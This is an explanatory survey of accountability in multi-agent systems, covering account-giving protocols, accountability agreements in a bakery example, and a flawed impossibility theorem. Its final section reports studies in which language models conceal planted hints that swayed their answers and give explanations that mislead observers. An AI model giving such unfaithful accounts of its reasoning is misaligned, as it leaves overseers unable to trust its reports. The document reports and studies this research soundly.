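The problem a wrong trace causes depends on where the error is. Suppose the map was thirty hours old, but a wrong time stamp led the robot to believe it was two hours old. The robot's reply is valid and correctly explains the decision, because the robot acted on that belief. The coordinator can discover the mistake only by checking another source, such as the mapping drone's flight log.

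Suppose the robot never considered a flight, and a fault in its software added the norm and the map's age to the record afterwards. A reply based on this record is not valid, because it does not match the reasoning that took place. But the coordinator cannot tell, because the coordinator sees only the record. The definition sets a standard for truthful replies but includes no way for the account-taker to check them. For LLM agents, only experiments can show whether the reasons they state are the ones that led to their actions.

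### Recording less than everything

A full trace takes up a lot of space, and much of it will never matter. Cranefield and colleagues therefore state when an agent may keep a reduced record. Let f be the procedure that reduces a trace τ to the record f(τ). The reduction is acceptable for a scope S if, for every question q within S, every possible trace τ and every filling σ,

τ ⊨ σ(q) if and only if f(τ) ⊨ σ(q),

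where both sides use only the facts relevant to the question. The reduced record must give every answer that the full trace would give, and no others.

For example, the robot could save space by recording only whether its map was "under a day old" or "a day old or more". This is enough to determine whether the norm allowed a flight, but not whether the robot could have requested one if the threshold had been an hour, because a map under a day old might be two hours old or ten minutes old. If the coordinator may ask such questions, the robot must record the map's actual age.

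The condition preserves the robot's answers but not necessarily the reasons behind them. If the robot keeps only the entry "flight not permitted" from its full trace, it can still correctly answer whether its norms allowed a flight. But if it is asked for its reasons, it can only repeat that they did not. A designer who wants useful accounts therefore also has to include questions about the norm and the map's age in the scope.

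The reverse problem arises with robots that already exist. The owner of a donated robot may be unable or unwilling to change what it logs, so the coordinator has to work out which questions can be answered from the existing log. Cranefield and colleagues leave this as a question for research.

### Asking why, and why not something else

The most developed method for answering such questions comes from debugging. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, defines an explanation as an earlier point where the program could have gone another way and the action would not have happened. Since an action usually depends on many such points, the program reports the nearest one, and the programmer can ask "why?" again to go further back.

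His method covers four kinds of question: why the agent did or didn't do something, and why it believed or didn't believe something. The programs consist of plans, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can use it. If the agent did not take an expected step, then either the condition of the plan containing that step was false, the plan failed before reaching the step, or another plan had already succeeded. The agent did not make the mapping flight because the condition about the map's age was false.

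Winikoff demonstrates the method on a simulated robot that has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. While holding one blue block, the robot tries to pick up another and fails. The programmer asks why it tried. The program answers that a plan applied because the second block was blue, blue was the next colour needed, and the robot was not holding that block. The programmer asks why the robot believed it was not holding that block, and the program answers that this had been true since the start. The plan should instead have required that the robot was not holding any block, and the programmer can now correct it. A fine would have signalled to the robot that something was wrong, without identifying the mistake in this condition.

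There is some evidence that asking "why?" and "why not?" helps people find faults. Winikoff cites experiments by Ko and Myers in which a tool for asking these questions cut the time programmers needed to debug programs in a teaching language to an eighth. A programmer has the whole program and its trace, but Cranefield and colleagues note that an account-taker may see only part of the trace and may ask long after the event. The effects of a robot's actions are also less certain in the real world than in a simulation, so an explanation may only be able to give the most likely cause.

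A correct explanation can still be too long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens explanations by having them answer only why the agent did one thing instead of another. BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents choose plans by comparing their goals with what they believe. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop. Explaining why it took its own card instead of a colleague's takes only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The method drops goals that both alternatives would have served, and assumes that the questioner accepts everything the agent did earlier.

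The median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same across 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, even as the full explanations grew beyond ten parts. Winikoff then tested both kinds on people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Among the 104 people whose responses he analysed, those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more on a five-point scale than those who read full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

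This result is a reason to avoid long accounts, but trust is the wrong measure of a good account. An account-taker needs to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct, and a good account of a bad decision should lower trust. A study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and co-workers, cited by Winikoff, comes closer to measuring whether an explanation helps with that judgment. People given contrastive explanations were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than those given ordinary "why" explanations.

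A contrastive answer is useful only if it compares the action with the alternative the questioner had in mind. If the coordinator asks why the robot took the detour instead of the direct road, the answer is the rescue robot. If the coordinator asks why it took the detour instead of waiting for the rescue to finish, the answer might depend on how long the robot expected the rescue to last. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes extending this kind of questioning from programmers to the people who use robots. These users may not know which alternatives the robot had, so they may need to ask about several.

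### Questioning the norm

Cranefield and Oren want the account-taker to ask why something happened, and also what would have happened if the agent had known something else or had followed a different plan or norm. These what-if questions help the account-taker choose a remedy.

Suppose the coordinator asks, "What would you have done if the threshold had been one hour?" The robot can answer from its trace and the proposed norm. Its map was two hours old and its mission had enough priority, so it could have requested a flight. The trace cannot show whether the flight would have revealed the obstacle in time. That depends on whether a drone was free, how quickly it could have arrived, and whether the obstacle was visible from the air. Answering that question requires a model of the relief operation, and the delivery robot's may be poor.

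The coordinator could also have asked a technician a what-if question before postponing the mapping drones' maintenance. After the inquiry into the failed drones, a new norm required that consultation.

Cranefield and colleagues expect the account-taker and the agent to be able to dispute beliefs, plans, norms and values as well as ask about them. The account-taker might assert that another plan would have been better, and the agent might defend its choice. In the scenario, the robot has a complete defence because it followed its norm, but this defence also indicates that the norm should be changed.

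*Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) discusses a lender whose algorithm rejects creditworthy black applicants although it uses no criterion related to race. In one version, the regulator calls the lender to account and finds that it broke no rule, did not foresee the result and was not negligent. The lender was accountable, because the regulator could demand an explanation, but it was not to blame. The regulator can then close the gap in the rules and make lenders report their results every quarter. The lender then has to change its algorithm or risk breaking the new rules.

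### Judgment and remedies

To reach a judgment, the account-taker has to decide how much bad luck excuses, since an agent could try to blame any failure on chance. Cranefield and Oren suggest looking at how people use best practice. A city that builds its storm drains for a once-in-twenty-years flood can more easily defend itself after a once-in-a-century flood if other cities build to the same standard. Similarly, the delivery robot has a better excuse for meeting an unmapped obstacle if well-run relief operations also rely on maps two hours old. Nobody has yet worked out how to represent best practice for software agents, or how it should change after an inquiry exposes a weakness.

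Cranefield and Oren take four kinds of remedy from Gibbons, who writes about failures in public services. Redress gives people what they should have received, such as the supplies sent by air. Compensation pays for the harm. A guarantee of non-repetition changes rules, training or monitoring, as when the coordinator lowers the map threshold from a day to an hour. Gibbons counts sanctions as the fourth kind.

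One remedy does not replace another. The new threshold does not help the people whose condition has already worsened, just as a new lending rule does not help applicants the lender has already rejected. If the coordinator flew in the supplies without changing the threshold, the next robot with a two-hour-old map would be in the same position.

Some remedies change an agent's procedures instead of its norms. After a mapping drone lost power in the cold and crashed, the coordinator sent every drone information about how temperature affects battery life and required them to use it in their pre-flight checks. No penalty could have supplied that information. Cranefield and Oren concede that perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed the change. They compare the danger of applying a remedy too widely to universities demanding more and more paperwork from all their staff after individual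 failures. A remedy applied to every agent adds work each time an agent follows it, so the account-taker has to weigh that work against the risk of another failure.

### What the agent must be able to do

Cranefield and colleagues say an agent needs four capacities to take part in all this, plus a fifth if its actions affect people.

| Capacity | What the agent must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-aware | Recognise what others expect of it, including answers, and take this into account when planning | The robot knows that it may have to explain a late delivery |
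| Answerable | Answer questions about past decisions within the agreed scope | It reports the norm and the map's age |
| Argumentative | Take part in longer exchanges that challenge and justify beliefs, plans, norms and values | It defends the detour against the suggestion that it should have waited |
| Meta-cognitive | Change its own way of deciding as a result | It adopts the one-hour threshold |
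| Value-aware | Consider how much weight the people it serves give to different values | It treats a casualty rescue as more important than its delivery |

The fourth capacity, called "meta-cognitive", only requires the agent to accept changes to its plans, norms or methods of choosing between them. The agent need not monitor its own thinking, although the name suggests it. In an open system this capacity creates a risk, because a rival posing as the coordinator could give the robot a harmful norm. The robot therefore has to check that whoever requests a change is entitled to make it, and perhaps refuse some changes even then.

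Chopra and Singh agree that these capacities are useful for agents that respond to accountability requirements. They would also let everyone concerned negotiate the norms, so that the group could drop a norm that agents often have to break for good reason. The delivery robot could then object to its map threshold before a delivery failed, instead of waiting for an inquiry.

### What to record, what to say and when to ask

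When Cranefield and Oren returned to the subject in 2026, they left out the formal definition of a valid reply and treated several of the questions behind it as unsolved, including what to record. The reduced record works if the designer knows the scope in advance, but in an open system the two parties may disagree about what is relevant. The robot may not know how much detail to keep, or whether to monitor events outside its control, such as changes to a road it has already left. If it works for several clients at once, a full record of one job may reveal confidential information about another. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is always a provably correct choice, and suggest that the organisation's norms may have to determine what to record.

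Another open question is what counts as an account. If the robot sends a summary instead of its whole trace, it has to judge what the coordinator knows and needs, and it can leave things out. The coordinator can ask for more, but only about gaps it notices. Cranefield and Oren also point out that there is no general protocol for the debate, which may combine requests for information, attempts to persuade and a joint search for causes.

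The account-taker also has to decide whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose an inquiry takes 5 units of the coordinator's time and has a one in ten chance of exposing a faulty norm, and that correcting the norm would save 3 units for each robot that follows it. The expected saving is 0.3 units if only one robot follows the norm, which doesn't justify the inquiry, but 6 units if twenty do, which does. A program whose only goal is its own delivery would not ask in either case, although the whole operation could gain from the answer. The group may therefore need a norm that requires an inquiry after certain failures.

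The calculation is easy once the numbers are known, but Cranefield and Oren warn that estimates of the wider benefits are often speculative. They suggest that agents might learn to estimate these benefits from experience, and propose a simulated relief operation in which researchers could test this. The robot faces the same uncertainty earlier than the coordinator, because it has to commit resources to keeping records before anyone knows which delivery will fail.

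## How accounts are passed between agents and used to repair failures

Even a complete record of a failure is of little use if it stays with an agent that cannot fix the problem. In *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) give the example of an agent that fails to deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road to the recipient. They argue that sanctions have little value, if any, when an agent did its best and something outside its control stopped it. A fine would not remove the tree, and someone with a saw could remove it only after being told about it.

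*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) adds that if a blocked agent has no way to report what stopped it, the system treats it as a violator and punishes it, while nobody investigates or fixes the problem. The argument covers only failures that the agent could not have avoided. A courier that never set out could falsely blame a fallen tree. If a tree really did block the road, a fine might still teach the courier to check the road reports before leaving, but even a deserved fine would not get the tree removed.

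### The right to ask and the ability to answer

Baldoni and his co-workers want agents to agree in advance who will report to whom. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, write an accountability agreement as

AA(x, y, r, u),

where x is the account-giver, y is the account-taker, u is the task in question, and r is the condition that must hold before y may ask. For the parcel, x could be the courier, y the dispatcher, u the delivery, and r the passing of the deadline. The agreement does not oblige the courier to deliver anything. It only obliges the courier to report on the delivery when the dispatcher asks.

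The agreement is inactive until the deadline, and the dispatcher has no right to an account before then. After the deadline, the dispatcher may request one, which obliges the courier to answer. Answering fulfils that obligation but does not end the agreement, so the dispatcher may ask again later.

The right to ask for an account is what Chopra and Singh call standing and Baldoni and colleagues call the normative dimension of accountability. A courier that passed the parcel to a subcontractor may owe an answer but not know what happened. The ability to answer, which Baldoni and colleagues call the structural dimension, requires the account-giver to have control over the task and to know what happened, either directly or through reports from other agents. They use the term accountability only when both dimensions are present. In their view, this distinguishes it from a business contract, which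 creates duties but does not equip anyone to explain what became of them.

### The bakery

Their main example is a bakery. Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes the bread, and Sheila sells it. Harold owns the bakery and does none of these things. They write the work as

(knead ∧ heat oven) · bake · sell,

where ∧ means that both tasks must happen, in either order, and · means that whatever is on the left must happen first. A third symbol, ∨, means that at least one of two things must happen.

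An agreement gives a customer who has placed an order the right to ask Harold about the whole process. Harold can only guess at the answer unless his employees report to him, so he needs four more agreements.

| Who answers Harold | About what | When Harold may ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mike | Kneading | Once the customer has ordered |
| Bart | Heating the oven | Once the customer has ordered |
| Bart | Baking | Once there is an order, the dough is ready and the oven is hot |
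| Sheila | Selling | Once all of that has happened and the bread is baked |

The right to ask about a step begins only when the earlier steps are complete. If the oven never heats up, Harold never gains the right to ask Bart why he did not bake. He does not need that right, because Bart's account of the oven already explains why there is no bread.

These agreements form a tree with the customer's agreement with Harold at the top. The branches divide the work into smaller parts, and at the end of each branch an agent reports on a single task for which it is responsible. "Responsible" here means that the agent accepted the task as part of its role, whether or not it is to blame for anything. Baldoni and colleagues prove that in such a tree a chain of agreements leads from the top to every task, so Harold can get an account of any step. If Bart had an apprentice who lit the oven, the chain would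 be one link longer. If nobody had accepted the job of heating the oven, Harold would still owe the customer an answer but would have no responsible person to get it from.

Each link must also be available when it is needed. In a second version of the example, Sheila sets the price according to the type of flour, which only Mike knows at first. She may ask Bart about the bread with the owner's authorisation, and Bart may ask Mike about the dough at any time, so Bart can ask whenever Sheila can. If Bart could question Mike only at closing time, Sheila would be entitled all day to an answer that Bart could not give until the evening. The formal definition of the tree prevents this by giving all the agreements along a branch the same condition, except that later steps also wait for earlier ones.

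Baldoni and colleagues call the resulting accounts "sound", meaning that each one can be traced back to the agent responsible for the task. A sound account can still be false, because Bart may misread the oven's temperature or lie about it, and Harold would pass the false account on to the customer. Long chains add more errors. If each agent passes on an account correctly with probability 0.9, an account that goes through three agents arrives intact with a probability of about 0.73. Often the only agent in a position to report a failure is the one that failed, and the failure itself can prevent the report, as when a robot's battery goes flat.

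### From an account to a repair

In the formal model, an account is a list of events that matter to the task. To find out whether something has gone wrong, one compares the list with the planned work and crosses off what is done. Once Mike has kneaded the dough, what remains is

heat oven · bake · sell.

If the oven then breaks down for good, no later events can complete the remaining work, and its value in the notation becomes 0. The list "dough kneaded, oven failed" therefore proves that a perturbation (a disturbance of the plan) has occurred. It does not identify the cause, such as a blown fuse, which may take a separate diagnosis to find. A formal account can thus lack the reason that a coordinator would want from a delivery robot, although the accounts in the programmed examples may include one.

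To make the bakery robust, the designer adds a second way for the work to end:

(the planned work) ∨ (the events in the account · a repair).

Harold takes responsibility for the repair and learns from Bart's account that it is needed. Baldoni and colleagues prove that if the repair follows the account, the extended plan ends properly. This is true almost by definition, since "repair" stands for any activity that overcomes the effects of the disturbance. The proof shows that the plan has a place for a repair and that whoever is in charge of it can learn that it is needed, but not that Harold will get the oven working.

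Ending properly requires only that the system stop in a consistent state, so a refund might be enough even though the customer goes home without bread. The repair may also be disrupted. A designer can plan a second repair for that case, and a third in case the second fails, but has to stop somewhere.

### Accounts in a programmed organisation

Baldoni and colleagues built their scheme into JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents, their shared environment and the organisation they belong to. A JaCaMo organisation divides a large goal into smaller ones and groups these into "missions". Agents take on roles, commit to the missions attached to those roles, and then receive obligations to achieve particular goals at particular times. The scheme adds accountability agreements to the organisation's norms.

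Baldoni and colleagues set out these norms in their first paper. One obliges the account-giver to produce the account when the condition r holds and the account-taker requests it. Another obliges the account-taker to carry out a repair when the account arrives and calls for one. The second norm does not prescribe a method, so the account-taker can choose the repair that best fits the account and its own skills.

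Under two further norms, a request fails if the condition does not hold or if asking is not part of the agent's mission. The designers have regimented the right to ask, which makes an improper request impossible, but an agent can still break its duty to answer. An agent that keeps silent may face a sanction, because the model retains ordinary sanctions for broken norms.

Sometimes no agent would ask for an account, because the agent that could solve a problem may not know that it exists, while the agent that has noticed it may lack the means to solve it. The organisation can therefore demand an account automatically as soon as an agent reports a failure. Programmers call this pattern exception handling: the part of a program that detects an error passes it to a part that can deal with it. Conventional exception handling usually assumes that the parts cooperate and that their code is open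 to inspection. Passing accounts only requires the agents to exchange messages in an agreed format, so it suits agents that cannot inspect one another's internal workings.

The examples, taken from the 2022 paper and the production-cell study, show how much an account can contain and what it leads to.

| Situation | Content of the account | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| One of two trucks on the same job is late | The reason and the roads concerned | The other driver avoids those roads |
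| A contractor fails to prepare a building site | An error code | An engineer drains a flooded site, or has archaeological remains removed so that the contractor can try again |
| Metal plates for a factory press are running out | The number of plates left | A robot cuts production to 70 per cent with five to ten plates left and to 30 per cent with two to four, and stops it with one or none |
| A lifting table in the factory fails to rise | Which of its two motors stopped | A robot schedules a repair |
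| The press slows down because a person is near | The reason and the person's position | A robot stops production if the person is too close |

Agents can also use accounts to learn from each other's successes. If one truck arrives early, the other driver may ask which roads it took and use the same shortcut.

In the factory, fining the feed belt would have been pointless because the supplier was late, whereas knowing the number of remaining plates let the robot work out how far to slow down. The code shows that programmers can use the platform's existing concepts of goals, norms and obligations to express this kind of cooperation. But Baldoni and colleagues offer their three scenarios as illustrations and measure nothing. They do not compare an organisation that passes on accounts with one that does not, count how many failures the agents repaired, or test what happens when an account is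 late, wrong or missing. Delay could matter a lot near the press, where the robot has to notice a warning, ask for the reason and wait for the answer before it can stop the machine.

### What has to be planned in advance

All of this suits an organisation with a designer, who decides how to divide the work, which disturbances to expect, who reports each one and what form the report takes. The building contractor's error code leads to a repair if the site is flooded or contains ancient remains, but the agreement provides no repair for poisoned soil, so the engineer can only improvise.

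The designer does not need to know which agents will fill the roles or how they work internally, so the scheme can be used in some open systems, where outsiders can join if they accept a role's duties. It is harder to apply to the earthquake relief operation, whose robots have no common employer or agreed division of work. Baldoni and colleagues also base each tree on a fixed distribution of responsibilities. They leave for future work the cases where an agent departs or the organisation splits one agent's job among several.

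A second limitation is that an account is a single message with fixed contents. The account-taker can ask again but cannot dispute the answer or ask a follow-up question that the designer did not foresee. In the relief scenario, such a scheme could have prompted the coordinator to send the supplies by air, but only follow-up questions could have uncovered the norm about old maps.

Baldoni and colleagues aim to reach the organisation's goal despite a disturbance, and regard work on revising norms as complementary. In their scheme, agents give accounts because they have met with difficulties, not because they have broken rules, so a short factual report is often enough. But a dispatcher who suspects that the courier never left the depot needs to be able to question the courier.

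The two approaches can be combined. Cranefield and colleagues define what makes an agent's reply valid, given that agent's trace. The tree determines whose trace to consult and how an agent that did none of the work can get an answer. A designer could also make an open-ended inquiry one of the repairs that an account triggers, since a repair task may be complex and involve many agents.

### Outcomes that nobody can answer for

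The bakery works because each task has somebody who can answer for it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that this is impossible for some groups of people and AI agents. In its example, a system of agents reallocates ventilators in a hospital, overriding the physicians' rules, and then a patient dies. The physician did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen it.

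For each type of outcome, they divide responsibility into shares and set four conditions that the shares must meet:

- **Attributability.** An agent has a share only if its action made a causal difference to the outcome.
- **Foreseeability.** An agent's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given the agent's action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum.
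- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. For instance, a diagnostic model informs a treatment program, a physician reviews the program's recommendation, and her conclusions feed back into the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga rate each AI agent from 0 to 1 on how far it acts without human approval and on how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. They multiply the two ratings, and Λ is the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops.

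The analysis rests on three main assumptions. The first is that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and an autonomous part. The second is that the loop settles into a single stable state. The third is that an agent has some ability to foresee an outcome exactly when it has some causal influence on that outcome.

From these they derive a lemma: if an outcome depends only on the agents in the loop, none of those agents can foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n agents in the smallest loop, the shares can then add up to at most n × (1 − Λ). Completeness fails if this is less than 1, which is the case when

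Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three agents, the threshold is about 0.67. At Λ = 0.7, each agent can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 0.9, and at least 0.1 is left unassigned.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would not show that nobody can answer for the outcome, since three agents with 0.3 each bear a substantial share. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity condition. None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold. The hospital group has a Λ of 0.175 and a group of financial traders 0.621, while a group of elected officials and their AI systems has no feedback loop. Only a hypothetical, more autonomous version of the trading system reaches 0.7. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran experiments on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that these test the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes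 real systems.

The theorem does not follow, because the lemma is wrong. Suppose a loop has two possible outcomes, either the supplies arrive or they do not, and both depend only on the agents in it. Whatever an agent knows, its probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. With Λ at 0.7, the lemma limits both to 0.3, which is impossible.

The lemma wrongly assumes that not knowing another agent's thinking makes the result unpredictable. If supplies arrive nine times out of ten, anyone can predict their arrival with a probability of 0.9 without knowing how the route planner made its decision. A related formula in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the lemma leaves it out.

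The conditions can also conflict without any AI or feedback loop. Suppose a baker works alone and one loaf in ten burns. Her share of responsibility for a burnt loaf can be at most 0.1 under the foreseeability condition, but it must be 1 under completeness, because nobody else was involved. Each agent's probabilities for all the types of outcome add up to 1, so N agents can bear at most N units of responsibility in total. Completeness requires one unit for every type of outcome, so no division can satisfy both conditions if there are more types of outcome than agents. This contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that groups without mixed feedback loops are governable at any level of autonomy.

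The trouble comes from using probability to limit responsibility, which means that the rarer a disaster is, the less anyone can be held responsible for it, even someone who knew of the danger and took the risk. One can require some foresight before blaming anyone without making each person's share of responsibility proportional to how much they foresaw.

Even a corrected version of the theorem would not rule out the bakery tree, because the tree neither divides responsibility into shares nor depends on foresight. Bart can report that the oven failed even if he did not expect it to. Harold can answer the customer although he neither caused the failure nor foresaw it. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and a customer who complains to a bakery usually does not care which employee was at fault.

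Feedback loops create a different problem for the tree. Suppose a program decides how much bread a bakery makes and increases the amount whenever sales rise. Sheila lowers the price whenever unsold loaves pile up, which raises sales, so the program bakes more and she lowers the price again. By evening the bakery is selling at a loss. Sheila and the program can each give a true account of every decision they made, but neither had the task of watching for the spiral. If both report to Harold, he can spot it and set a minimum price without working out what fraction of the loss was Sheila's fault.

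### Finding the agent behind a failure

Harold has only two accounts to compare. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) addresses larger groups, in which small errors by many agents can add up to a serious one. Its framework logs the agents' interactions, traces responsibility through the network and looks for harmful patterns of behaviour. It then intervenes, for example by penalising particular agents or redistributing resources.

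Alqithami tested the framework in simulations with up to 100 agents and reports that the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90 per cent of the configurations he tried. This figure measures how often the interventions worked, not how accurate the tracing was, since redistributing resources across the whole network could stop hoarding without anyone knowing which agent began it.

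To measure the accuracy of tracing, an experimenter needs failures whose origin is known, for instance because somebody planted an error. For example, three LLM agents might arrange a delivery. The first reads the address from a message, the second plans the route, and the third checks the plan and sends it to the driver. The experimenter alters the address in the first agent's output, and the parcel goes to the wrong street. A tracing method succeeds if it identifies the first agent. The experimenter can repeat this with many errors in different places and count how often the method succeeds.

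When nobody knows which step caused a failure, an investigator can correct a suspected step and rerun the steps after it. LLM agents may act differently each time, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If the delivery succeeds in nine of ten reruns with the corrected address and in three of ten without it, the wrong address probably contributed to the failure. But correcting the third agent's check might save the delivery just as often, because a careful checker would have noticed the wrong street. Investigators would then know two steps at which someone could have prevented the failure, but not which agent should be held accountable for it.

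Even if the coordinator knows which message contained the wrong address, it may need an agreed division of tasks to know whom to ask about the failure to catch it. If the third agent had agreed to compare the address with the original message, it owes an account of why it missed the error, and the first agent owes an account of how the error arose. If the third agent only had to check that the route was passable, the coordinator has found a gap in the organisation and can assign the missing check to someone.

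## Whether an agent's stated reasons can be relied on

Once the coordinator knows which agent to ask, it must still decide whether to believe the answer. The agent may be lying. If it runs on a language model, its answer may also be a plausible story with no connection to what led it to act.

### Causes, considerations and justifications

"Why did you do that?" can be a request for the causes of an action, for the considerations the agent acted on, or for a justification that others can accept. Suppose the delivery robot takes a detour and arrives late. One cause is an outdated table in its route planner that rates the direct road as slow. The robot compared the two routes and chose the one it expected to be faster, so the consideration it acted on was expected speed. The detour also kept the direct road clear for ambulances. Most people would accept that as a justification, but the robot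 did not act on it because it had no information about the ambulances.

All of these statements are true, and the coordinator needs them for different purposes. It has to find the outdated table to get the next delivery there on time, and it has to know about the ambulances to decide whether the delay was acceptable. But if the robot mentioned only the ambulances, the coordinator would expect it to keep out of their way in future, and the robot will not do so when the direct road looks faster.

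Cranefield and Oren point out that "account" has long had two meanings. One is a record, such as a steward's financial accounts, which an auditor checks for accuracy against clear standards. The other is a narrative that excuses or justifies questionable conduct, such as a politician's, where the audience may disagree about the standards. An agent's account can mix the two, so a persuasive justification may distract the account-taker from a false statement about what the agent did or why.

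### What makes an agent answerable

Philosophers disagree about why people have to answer for their conduct. On a view associated with T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, a person is responsible for an action or attitude if it is connected to her capacity for evaluative judgment in a way that opens her, in principle, to demands for justification. Cranefield and Oren take this wording from a survey by Eshleman. The capacity is roughly the ability to judge that something counts for or against an action. Someone who pushes into a queue can be asked why her hurry mattered more than other people's, but she can't sensibly be asked to justify a sneeze, because it doesn't depend on her judgment.

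A planning robot that ranks missions by priority has at least a crude counterpart to such judgments, and its choices depend on the ranking. But a programmer chose the ranking, and if no argument from the coordinator could lead the robot to revise it, the demand for justification is better addressed to the programmer. An LLM agent, by contrast, can discuss the merits of almost any action, including actions it had no part in. On this view, an agent is answerable for an action only if the action is connected to its judgment, so whether an LLM agent is answerable depends partly on whether the reasons it states had anything to do with what it did.

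*Answerability without reasons* rejects the premise that we are answerable for intentional actions because we perform them for reasons. It argues that when we treat people as answerable, we are fundamentally concerned with practical standards, and that people are open to criticism because they have complex capacities for carrying out actions. For example, a customer can criticise a courier who sets out for the right house, loses count of the doors and leaves the parcel next door, even though the courier had no reason to leave it there.

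If this view applied to programs, the coordinator could compare the robot's conduct with the standard for deliveries without first establishing which reason led to it. That is attractive for LLM agents, whose conduct is easier to check than their reasons. But the argument is about people, and it is an open question whether a program that keeps track of its steps and corrects its mistakes has executive capacities in the relevant sense. Even after finding that the robot fell below the standard, the coordinator would still need to know the causes to decide what to change, and the considerations to predict what the robot will do in other circumstances.

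### Recorded reasoning and generated explanations

In a planning agent, the recorded reasoning can be the same reasoning that produced the action. Winikoff's block-carrying robot, for example, explained its mistake by citing the plan condition that had led to it. If the program logs its steps correctly, such an explanation is faithful, meaning it names the factors that produced the behaviour. The robot may still hold a false belief or follow a bad norm, but the explanation would reveal it.

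An LLM agent generates its explanation as it does all its text, piece by piece from the text that came before. If the coordinator asks afterwards why the agent took the detour, the model receives a record that includes the detour and writes something that fits it. Another model could do much the same with that record. The detour resulted from numerical operations inside the network, which an ordinary log does not contain. Cranefield and colleagues require a valid reply to follow from the trace of the agent's reasoning, but here the coordinator has no readable trace.

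Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can influence the action because the model's later output depends partly on it. But the model may also choose an action for some other reason and write reasoning that supports it. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

### Tests with planted cues

One kind of experiment introduces a possible influence on a model's answer and checks whether the model mentions it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint affected its answer, and a faithful explanation should say so. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is one of several studies of this type, and it used hidden cues. *Training Language Models to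 Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research had established that models' explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe the factors that determine their decisions.

The test is useful because the researcher knows one of the causes of the model's answer, but it works only on models that follow the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models do this less and less, so the test has less to measure. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. The test also provides little evidence about the accuracy of ordinary accounts, since a model may conceal a planted hint but describe its other reasons correctly, or admit to the hint and get the others wrong.

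### Whether explanations help others predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues measure how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers in similar cases. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, a reader should be better at guessing its diagnosis for a younger patient who is otherwise the same.

The researchers gave 18 models yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

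gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, their accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30 per cent. A perfect explanation would score 100 per cent, a useless one 0, and a misleading one less than 0.

All 18 models showed gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. The gain increased steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend, so a larger model will not necessarily give better accounts.

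Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited Qwen3-32B's score to 77.8 per cent, however good the explanations. It scored 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

An explanation might improve predictions without reflecting self-knowledge, because any sensible remark about heart disease might help the predictors. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The table shows the gains for the three best models in each family.

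| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanations (%) | Gain from another family's explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the outsiders' explanations provided about 90 per cent of the benefit. If the coordinator asks an LLM agent for its reasons, another capable model that knew only the situation and the decision could have provided most of the help in predicting the agent.

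Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the related question wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

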